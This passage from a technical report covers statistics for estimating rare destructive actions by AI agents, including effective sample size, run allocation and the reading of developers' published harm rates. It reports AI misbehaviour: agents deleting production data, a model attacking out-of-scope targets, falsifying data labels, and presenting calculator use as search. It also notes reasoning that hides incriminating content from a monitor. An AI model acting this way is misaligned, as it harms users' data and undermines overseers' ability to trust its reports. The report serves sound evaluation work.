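In the first test, agent B causes harm only if at least one of the 50 scenarios is dangerous, and there is a 90% chance (0.998^50) that none is. If exactly one is, all 100 runs of that scenario end in harm and the measured rate is 2%, ten times the true rate.

The second test uses a new scenario for every run, so it will almost surely detect harmful runs by both agents. Its results won't distinguish the agents, though, because each produces about ten harmful runs in ten different scenarios. Rerunning those scenarios would show the difference, because agent B would destroy data every time and agent A hardly ever would.

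### Effective sample size

An estimated harm rate varies from test to test because the scenarios are a sample and because the runs of each scenario are a sample too. For S randomly chosen scenarios with m runs each,

variance of the estimated rate = σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S × m)

The between-scenario variance, σ_b², is the variance of the scenario rates p_i. The within-scenario variance, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance of a single run once the scenario is fixed. Extra runs of the same scenarios reduce only the contribution of σ_w² to the variance of the estimate.

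Together the two variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one run of a random scenario. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from differences between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Agent A has ρ = 0 and agent B has ρ = 1. Substituting ρp(1 − p) for σ_b² and (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) for σ_w² gives

variance of the estimated rate = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With n independent runs the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The repeated runs are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent runs:

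effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| ρ | Effective sample size of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,513 |
| 0.1 | 459 |
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 1 | 50 |

More repeats can't raise the effective sample size above S/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, 50 scenarios are never worth more than 500 independent runs.

When harm is rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second run of a scenario ends in harm, given that the first did. In the concentrated version of the running example, where one scenario in 1,000 has a harm rate of 10%, ρ is about 0.1. If all of an agent's harm came from hazards like those Wang and colleagues rebuilt, where agents made the damaging mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, ρ would be at least about 0.2.

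A test with no harmful runs provides no estimate of ρ, so a cautious tester counts scenarios instead of runs. After a clean test of S random scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/S on the rate of harm, however many times the tester ran each one, because agent B's kind of harm remains possible. For 50 scenarios, the bound is about 6%. A tester willing to assume that ρ is at most 0.1 can instead use the effective sample size of 459, which gives a bound of about 0.65%. The clean test doesn't support that assumption, so a tester who relies on it should state it in the report.

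### Standard errors for repeated runs

A common mistake is to calculate the standard error as if all n runs were independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the overall mean from each result, adds up these deviations within each scenario, squares the scenario totals and adds the squares:

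clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared scenario totals)

If the runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, their deviations have the same sign and add up before the sum is squared, whereas the deviations of unrelated runs mostly cancel. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the result is almost the same as the ordinary standard error of the S scenario averages, which is easier to compute.

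In the earlier test of 200 scenarios with 50 runs each, one scenario produced twelve of the fourteen harmful runs. The measured harm rate is 0.14%. Treating the 10,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.037%, while the clustered standard error is 0.12%, more than three times as large. The estimated ρ is about 0.19, so the 10,000 runs measure the harm rate about as precisely as 960 independent runs would.

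Miller's examples concern related questions, not repeated runs. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Test suites for destructive actions often contain groups of related scenarios too. If a developer generates ten variations of each of 20 past incidents, the effective sample size may be closer to 20 than to 200, and the developer should cluster by incident.

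*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, attributes the factor of three to repeated sampling of the same question. In Miller's data, the factor came from different questions that shared a passage, but the formula applies to both cases.

Clustering the standard errors doesn't make the normal approximation accurate near zero. In the example above, the usual 95% interval would run from −0.10% to 0.38%, and the standard error depends almost entirely on one scenario. Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. When ρ is high, the relevant count is closer to the number of scenarios than to the number of runs.

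Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the noise between runs, unless testers want to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The effect on a harm test could be worse. The model in the earlier example, with its 3% chance of emptying a folder, would always choose the harmless command, so the test would show no harm however many times the developer repeated it.

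### Measured values of ρ

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measures ρ directly for ordinary task success. It ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 165 GAIA questions. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, ρ was 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, and 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model setups.

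When ρ is this high, repeated runs add much less information than their number suggests. GPT-4o attempted each of the 53 questions in GAIA's easiest level 64 times, for a total of 3,392 runs. With ρ = 0.56, those runs were worth about 93 independent ones. The model's success rate was 22.7%, with a 95% interval of about 8.7 points on either side. Treating the runs as independent would have given an interval of only 1.4 points on either side.

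Estimates of ρ from a few runs per question tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, two runs per question gave 0.43, compared with 0.30 from all 64. The study's formula uses the spread of the observed question averages, which differ partly by chance when each comes from only two runs. Subtracting σ_w²/m from the observed variance of the averages removes most of this error.

The ρ for destructive actions may be quite different from the ρ for success on the same scenarios. An agent that lacks a skill might fail a task on every run, which gives a high ρ for success, but delete a file in only one run in a hundred.

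### The best number of repeats

If new scenarios cost nothing extra, the developer should use a new one for every run. For a fixed number of runs, dividing them differently doesn't change the within-scenario term of the variance, but the between-scenario term falls as the number of scenarios rises. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 runs in which the between-scenario variance is five times the within-scenario variance. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 scenarios of four runs each than with 10 scenarios of 40.

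Good scenarios do cost something, because somebody has to build the database, set the permissions and check the grader. Let c_s be the cost of preparing a scenario and c_r the cost of a run. A budget C then pays for S = C/(c_s + m × c_r) scenarios. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = [p(1 − p)/C] × (c_s + m × c_r) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the last two brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is ρ × c_r × m, which grows with m, and the other is (1 − ρ) × c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

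best m = √[(c_s/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a scenario costs £100 to prepare and £1 to run. With ρ = 0.05, the best m is √(100 × 19), or about 44. With ρ = 0.5, it is √100, or 10. The table shows the effective sample size that £100,000 would buy:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| 10 | 909 | 6,270 | 1,653 |
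| 44 | 694 | 9,700 | 1,358 |
| 200 | 333 | 6,088 | 663 |

The optimum is fairly flat. At ρ = 0.05, halving or doubling the 44 runs reduces the effective sample size by only about 10%. Using the wrong ρ matters somewhat more. A developer who plans for ρ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.05 loses 35% of the effective sample size, and one who plans for 0.05 when the true value is 0.5 loses 18%.

Survey statisticians face the same choice. A chapter on household surveys from the UN Statistics Division discusses how many areas to select and how many households to interview in each. In medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, planners who underestimate ρ can end up with a severely underpowered study, according to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*. A developer could make the same error by assuming a low ρ, testing few scenarios, and then reporting the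 precision calculated in the plan.

When the list of scenarios is fixed, the only decision is how many times to run each one. Miller calculates the effect of repeated runs for questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Compared with a single run of each question, two runs cut the variance of the estimated mean by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

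### How the aim changes the answer

The formula for the best m applies to an average rate. For all-of-k success, the tester needs at least k runs of each scenario to count combinations, and extra runs improve the estimate more than they do for the mean. Suppose every scenario has a success probability of 80% and the budget is 2,000 runs. The estimate of all-of-8 success has a standard deviation of 2.1 points with 200 scenarios run 10 times each, 1.8 points with 100 scenarios run 20 times, and 1.5 points with 20 scenarios run 100 times. All three tests would estimate the mean success rate equally well. Real scenarios differ, however, and 20 may be a poor sample, so the last option is attractive only if the tester cares about those 20 in particular.

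Ranking scenarios by danger depends almost entirely on repeating runs of each scenario rather than adding new ones. By the formula for comparing two models, it takes about 97 runs of each scenario to distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of 1%. A developer may need such a ranking to decide which permissions to remove first.

If the aim is to find any failure, a new scenario is always at least as good as a repeat when both cost the same. The first run of a scenario reveals harm with probability p_i. A second run helps only if the first was clean, so it adds p_i(1 − p_i) to the chance of finding harm. Repeats become worthwhile when a new scenario costs much more than a run. In the concentrated version of the running example, at £100 per scenario and £1 per run, the cheapest search runs each scenario about 25 times. Finding the first dangerous scenario this way costs about £135,000 on average,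 compared with about £1 million when running each scenario once.

### Using a few repeats to check precision

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester may need repeated runs to know how precise an estimate is, even when the estimate doesn't need them. If five runs of a task would all have the same outcome, one run gives the right score for that task. But after one run, the tester can't rule out that the other four would differ, so an interval that is valid in every case has to stay wide.

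The method runs every task once and a random subset of tasks twice. It then counts how many of the repeated pairs disagree, and a low count justifies a narrower interval. When the runs of each task all agree, repeating a fixed fraction of the tasks lets the interval's width shrink in proportion to 1/S instead of 1/√S.

They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The results covered 16 model configurations, each with five outputs for each of 880 tasks. The budget of 1,100 outputs covered one for every task and a second for 220 of them. The comparison method drew 1,100 of the 4,400 outputs at random. At 95% confidence, the new intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The median squared error of the estimated score was 87% lower.

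The advantage did not carry over to agents. In tests on recorded agent episodes, where each run consisted of up to two episodes, the new interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. Versions that skipped some tasks to allow more repeats produced intervals about 30% wider than those from random sampling.

The method is also poorly suited to rare harm. If all 1,100 sampled outputs were harmless, the upper end of its interval for the harm rate among the 4,400 would be about 0.45%, compared with about 0.3% for random sampling. With second runs of only 220 tasks, the interval has to allow for harm among the unexamined outputs. The interval covers only those 4,400 planned outputs, so a bound for new runs or new scenarios would need an extra margin. Cheng and colleagues state that readers must not treat these efficiency estimates as safety guarantees.

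### Neyman allocation after a pilot

Equal numbers of runs waste effort if some scenarios are much more predictable than others. For a fixed list of S scenarios with m_i runs of scenario i, the variance of the estimated average is

(1/S²) × [p_1(1 − p_1)/m_1 + p_2(1 − p_2)/m_2 + … + p_S(1 − p_S)/m_S]

The variance is smallest when m_i is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. A scenario with a harm rate of 50% should get about five times as many runs as one with a harm rate of 1%, and a scenario with a rate of zero needs hardly any.

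The tester doesn't know the p_i in advance, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use part of the budget for a pilot in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. If the budget averages 16 runs per task, for example, the pilot runs each task six times. The method fits a beta distribution to all the tasks' success rates and combines it with each task's own results to estimate that task's variance. It then allocates the remaining runs using Neyman's rule, with at least one new run for every task. The final score is a weighted average of the estimates from the two stages. Fixing the weights before the test and using fresh runs in the second stage keeps the score unbiased.

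The experiments used six Qwen models and 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 1,024 recorded answers to each question from each model. Compared with equal allocation, the method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64 runs. An allocation based on the true rates would have reduced the variance by about 60%.

These gains apply only to within-scenario variance. If a developer wants to estimate the harm rate across all the situations an agent may meet, the between-scenario variance, σ_b²/S, remains. With ρ = 0.5 and 64 runs per scenario, within-scenario variance is only 1.5% of the total, so cutting it by a third reduces the total variance by half a percent.

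### Why pilots mislead when harm is rare

For example, a test might have 200 scenarios, of which one has a harm rate of 10%, twenty have a rate of 1% and 179 are harmless. If the tester runs each scenario ten times as a pilot, on average about 18 of the twenty 1% scenarios will show no harm, and there is a 35% chance that the 10% scenario will show none either. If the tester then estimates variances directly from the pilot, every scenario that showed no harm will have an estimated variance of zero and get few or no further runs, even though the twenty 1% scenarios together account for two thirds of the harm.

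The pilot also overestimates some risks. About two of the scenarios with a true rate of 1% will probably show one harmful run in ten, an observed rate of 10%. Each then gets as many of the remaining runs as a scenario whose true rate is 10%, which is about three times its ideal share.

Shen, Li and colleagues measured the effect of these false zeros. A version of their method that estimated each task's variance from its own pilot results reduced the overall variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though they chose its settings with hindsight. Their full method, which gives every task a positive variance, did better. But in one case where almost all the tasks had success rates near 0 or 1, the overall variance was up to 2.4% higher than with equal allocation.

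In a test for destructive actions, nearly all scenarios would have rates near zero. Fitting a shared distribution would keep the tester from abandoning scenarios after a clean pilot, but it can't distinguish the eighteen scenarios with a 1% rate from the 179 harmless ones when all of them have produced ten clean runs. If the whole pilot is clean, every scenario gets the same estimated variance, and the second stage divides the runs equally again. To do better, the tester needs information from outside the pilot, such as which scenarios give the agent permission to delete a production database.

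### How much of a benchmark is enough

Developers who can't afford to run a whole benchmark often run part of it. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used completed public results to measure when a partial run supports the same conclusion as the full run about which of two agents is better. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the task results in many random orders and checked the verdict at successive fractions of the tasks. A fraction counted as sufficient if wrong verdicts were at most 5% in each direction, the tasks covered every group (such as each software repository) in proportion, and at most 25% of comparisons were undecided.

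| Benchmark | Fraction of tasks needed to tell which agent scores higher |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | not reached at 95% |

On both SWE-bench sets, the limiting factor was undecided comparisons rather than wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the Verified tasks, wrong verdicts stayed within the limit, but 94% of the comparisons were undecided. On Lite, the required fraction of tasks fell to 55% when the question was whether one agent led by more than 5 percentage points, and to 35% for a lead of more than 10 points.

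Huang also tried running the cheapest τ-bench tasks first. A quarter of the tasks then accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but they never covered the subject areas in the required proportions. This approach missed four of the five comparisons in which one agent truly led by more than 5 points. Dividing the tasks among groups by Neyman's rule made 75% of the tasks sufficient on SWE-bench Lite. That calculation used variances from the completed results, which a developer wouldn't have during a live test.

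The results come from comparing success rates on fixed sets of tasks, so they don't show that 15% of a safety suite would be enough. If one scenario in the suite produces all the harm, a random 15% of the scenarios includes it only 15% of the time. A developer might correctly judge which agent is more capable and still miss the scenario in which either agent deletes the database.

### Searching for the most damaging failures

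An adaptive search uses each result to decide what to run next. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested such a search on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, using 824 recorded GPT-4o runs. They gave each scenario a fixed impact score: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change that required payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change and 1 for a lookup. They wanted to collect as many impact points from failed runs as possible.

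The method is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it keeps a beta distribution of plausible failure rates, given the results so far. Before each run, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few runs have wide distributions, so they still get chosen sometimes. To get a starting estimate for scenarios it hasn't run, the full version also fits a model that predicts failure from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves payment.

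| Allocation | Share of the maximum impact points, 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the full method collected 3.5 times as many impact points as equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% for equal allocation. Most of this gain didn't require Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which picked a random scenario 10% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, collected 82.1% of the maximum, which is what an oracle that knew every recorded result in advance could collect.

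The figures overstate how much a developer would learn, because a scenario's impact points are counted again each time it fails. The oracle's total of 250 points for 50 runs came from 50 failures worth 5 points each, and would be the same however few scenarios produced them. A search could therefore score well by repeating a few scenarios that reliably fail, while revealing only a few problems. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. A developer could correct for this by counting only the first failure in each scenario or reducing the points for later ones.

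Failures were also common in these data, with about 43% of runs failing under equal allocation, and they were task failures, not destructive actions. When harm occurs in one run in 10,000, 50 runs will nearly always be clean, leaving no failures to guide the search. The impact scores would still direct it towards scenarios with irreversible actions, which is useful unless the scores are wrong and the search neglects scenarios that matter. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs is unexamined, not verified as safe.

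### Turning found failures into a rate

An adaptive search runs more trials on scenarios where the agent fails, so the fraction of failed runs overstates the failure rate. In the 50-run airline test, about 87% of the runs chosen by Thompson sampling failed, compared with 43% under equal allocation with the same agent and scenarios.

Testers can correct for this by weighting each run in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The lecture notes *Cluster Sampling* give the standard form, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability that it enters the sample. Suppose 1,000 scenarios are equally common in real use, and 50 of them let the agent delete a database. A tester runs each of those 50 scenarios 20 times and sees ten harmful runs in 1,000. The tester runs each of the other 950 once and sees no harm. The raw fraction is 10 in 1,950, or 0.51%. But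 the risky scenarios make up only 5% of use and have a measured harm rate of 1%, so the reweighted estimate is 0.05%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the scenarios that got the fewest runs. After 950 clean runs, the other scenarios could still have an average harm rate of about 0.3%, which would contribute six times as much harm as the tester found in the risky group. A tester searching for failures has no reason to run these scenarios more, but one who wants a tight bound on the overall rate does.

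Reweighting is harder when the selection depends on earlier results, as in Thompson sampling, because the chance of choosing a scenario changes after every run and the developer has to record it each time. Reweighting also can't correct for scenarios that have no chance of being selected. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping two budgets, one for estimating the rate from a random sample of scenarios and one for an adaptive search for failures to fix. The estimate then uses only the results from the random sample.

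## What developers' published rates measure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives two very different rates for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which can both be right because they measure different things. In office tasks that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs. In replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, 0.135% of its responses were flagged for serious misbehaviour, a category that covers much more than destroying data.

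The office figure comes from a provoked test, in which testers build situations that make destruction likely. It is therefore a conditional rate, the rate of harm once the agent is in such a situation. The coding figure estimates the harm rate in ordinary use, based on replayed traffic, in which a new model continues tasks from past real use.

### How the two rates fit together

An agent's overall rate of destructive actions in ordinary use is p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …, where p_i is the rate in situation i and w_i is that situation's share of ordinary use. A provoked test measures one or a few of the p_i, while replayed traffic estimates p. A change in one p_i changes p by w_i times that amount.

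Suppose a developer replaces an old agent with a new one that is ten times safer when it finds a powerful access token, and no safer otherwise:

| Situation (invented figures) | Share of runs | Harm rate, old agent | Harm rate, new agent | Harmful runs per million, old | Harmful runs per million, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful access token within reach | 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.8% | 80 | 8 |
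| Ambiguous request to clean up files | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Everything else | the rest | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | | | | 91 | 19 |

A provoked test with access tokens would show a tenfold improvement. In ordinary use, the harm rate would fall slightly less than fivefold, because clean-up requests, which the test left out, would then cause more than half of the harm.

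The new agent's conditional rate of 0.8% is also about 420 times its rate in ordinary use, and calculating one from the other requires knowing how often tokens are within reach. At a firm where tokens are within reach in 1 run out of 20, the new agent would cause about 400 harmful runs per million from that hazard alone, over four times the old agent's total in average use. The shares can also change because the agent improved. If users trust the new agent more and give it powerful tokens ten times as often, the first row goes back to 80.

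Replayed traffic has the opposite weakness, because it contains few examples of any rare hazard. OpenAI's replay for GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 54,218 coding tasks. A hazard that arises in 1 in 10,000 tasks would come up about five times. An agent that destroyed data in 30% of those cases would have a 20% chance of completing the replay without destroying any.

### Anthropic's test on production systems

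Anthropic tests whether its models take destructive actions on production systems. The rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

This kind of test needs relatively few runs because the rates are high. By the usual formula for comparing two models, about 120 runs of each are enough to distinguish a rate of 8.2% from one of 0.8%. If the tested situations made up 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs and nothing else caused harm, finding the same difference with ordinary tasks would take about 129,000 runs of each model.

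The 0.8% applies to the tested situations, not to ordinary runs, so it doesn't imply that a fleet of Mythos Preview agents making a million runs a day would destroy production data 8,000 times daily. The fall from 25.0% to 0.8% is good evidence that the later model handles these situations better. Actual losses would fall thirtyfold only if these situations caused nearly all of them and arose as often as before. In the system card for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

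Conditional rates from different tests aren't comparable either. The choice of situations could explain most of the gap between this 0.8% and the 18% to 33% that Wang and colleagues measured on rebuilt incidents.

### Restarting from transcripts that ended in destruction

Anthropic has also resampled from transcripts of runs that ended in destruction. The tester cuts a transcript off before the destructive step and lets a model continue from there. The situations are realistic because an agent got into them, and each has led to destruction at least once.

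The choice of transcripts makes 100% a misleading baseline for the new model. All of the original runs ended in destruction, but some came from situations where destruction was unlikely and the old model happened to act destructively.

Suppose an old model meets 10,000 situations once each. In 100 of them it has a 40% chance of destroying data, and in the other 9,900 a 1% chance. On average, the first group produces 40 destructive transcripts and the second produces 99. If the tester reruns the old model once from each of those 139 starting points, the model will destroy data in about 17 of the reruns (40 × 0.4 + 99 × 0.01), or 12%. A new model that was no safer would therefore appear to have cut the rate from 100% to 12%.

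The right baseline is the old model's rate when it restarts from the same points. If harm is rare and the developer reruns the old model from the start of its known failures, this rate also estimates the intraclass correlation ρ.

Even with the right baseline, the result favours the new model. The transcripts show where the old model went wrong, so they contain no situations that only the new model handles badly. The new model also starts from a point reached through the old model's earlier steps. On its own, it might never reach that point if it checks for backups at the start, or might reach it more often if it takes more initiative.

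### OpenAI's tests with planted data and office tasks

OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction is also a provoked test. The testers plant the user's changes adversarially, so the test measures how often a model overwrites changes in a workspace designed to make it do so. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites in this test.

Instructions also affect the measured rate. OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with additional instructions to prevent overwriting, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. A team whose own scaffold omits these instructions may therefore get a different rate from the published one, particularly with an older model.

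Instructions have a larger effect in the office tests. These tests place agents in applications for email, messaging, sales and project management, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

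| Model | Destructive action, no policy | Destructive action, with policy | Any unintended outcome, no policy | Any unintended outcome, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-6 Astra looks clearly better at avoiding destruction when tested without the policy, but all four models score 0.0% with it, which is the setup most users have. These zeros are hard to interpret because they are reported without the number of runs. If each came from 300 runs, for example, the true conditional rate could still be as high as 1%.

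Small changes to a scenario can matter as much as a change of model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra very hard simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the stated scope didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets or took similar out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs. When the scope more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It did so in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. These tests show that a few sentences in the prompt can reduce a conditional rate by a factor of ten or more, though they didn't measure data loss.

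### Deployment simulation, step by step

Estimating the rate in ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary situations. OpenAI gets one from its records of past use, with a method it calls deployment simulation:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
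3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and calculate the share of responses it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step distinguishes this method from most safety tests, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, before looking at the real rates. However, those forecasts used an update to the method that OpenAI made after GPT-5.4 came out. They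 analysed the earlier models retrospectively.

They measure error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. They add half a flag to every count to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, a forecast sample and a real sample of the same size count as a perfect match if neither contains any flags, even though both may be too small to reveal a rare failure.

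### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, with tail errors of roughly ten times. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

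In the running example, the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and there are a million runs a day, so 100 runs a day are destructive. A forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.5 would predict 67, which would be good enough for most planning. A forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 would predict about five.

Williams and colleagues found the source of the large errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment or chance. This difference accounted for most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering may therefore fix much of the problem, and OpenAI has since changed how it generates the responses.

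A simple alternative to these forecasts is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Deployment simulation was closer to the actual rate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better when rates changed substantially, beating the assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer can't know before release which kinds those will be, but sudden changes most need a warning. The simulation predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

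Rates in ordinary use also vary over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A forecast based on last spring's conversations might therefore be inaccurate even if the simulation were perfect.

None of this directly validates forecasts of data loss. The 1.3 million conversations exclude Codex, business accounts, programs that call the model through OpenAI's API, and chats with file attachments, which are most of the places where an agent could delete something valuable. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million conversations.

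Outside testers also lack the developer's records. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, but were still informative. To apply the method to destructive actions, a tester would need public records of agents at work, including copies of the files and systems they were working on.

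### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation isn't enough for a coding agent. The next response may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the repository and servers have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the losses the developer wants to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues developed this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees, separate from the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They gave the simulator four aids:

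- the record of the original run, so that the same command can get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model the original and simulated versions of a run and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

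This average may overstate how well the simulator handles destructive actions. The original record helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model sends a command to delete a storage volume and the old one never did, the simulator has to guess whether the command would have succeeded, prompted for confirmation or failed with a permission error. Only a command that succeeded would be a destructive action under the definition used here. Simulated runs destroy nothing real, so a count of flags measures bad conduct, some of which would have caused no loss.

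Some evidence suggests that the coding simulations work. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. Later, a simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. This second check was fairly easy to pass because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

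### Results on internal Codex tasks

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, each with at least one tool call and a workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, and a monitoring model graded each new turn for severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI later did the same for GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Flags at severity 3 or above | Rate | Flags at severity 4 |
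|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 0.063% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the same 54,218 | 73 | 0.135% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 0.083% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the same 50,319 | 66 | 0.131% | 0 |

The difference between 34 and 73 flags is too large to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split of the 107 flags at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 53% lower, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% lower.

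This calculation treats the tasks as independent, although some may have come from the same projects. The difference would remain significant at the usual 5% level unless the standard error were nearly twice as large. The result for GPT-6 Sol is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 42 to 66 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and moderate clustering of tasks by project could mean it is no longer significant. The gap between the two GPT-6 models' rates, 0.063% and 0.083%, could easily be due to chance.

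Part of the measured improvement might come from the grading. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### What the flags and the zeros cover

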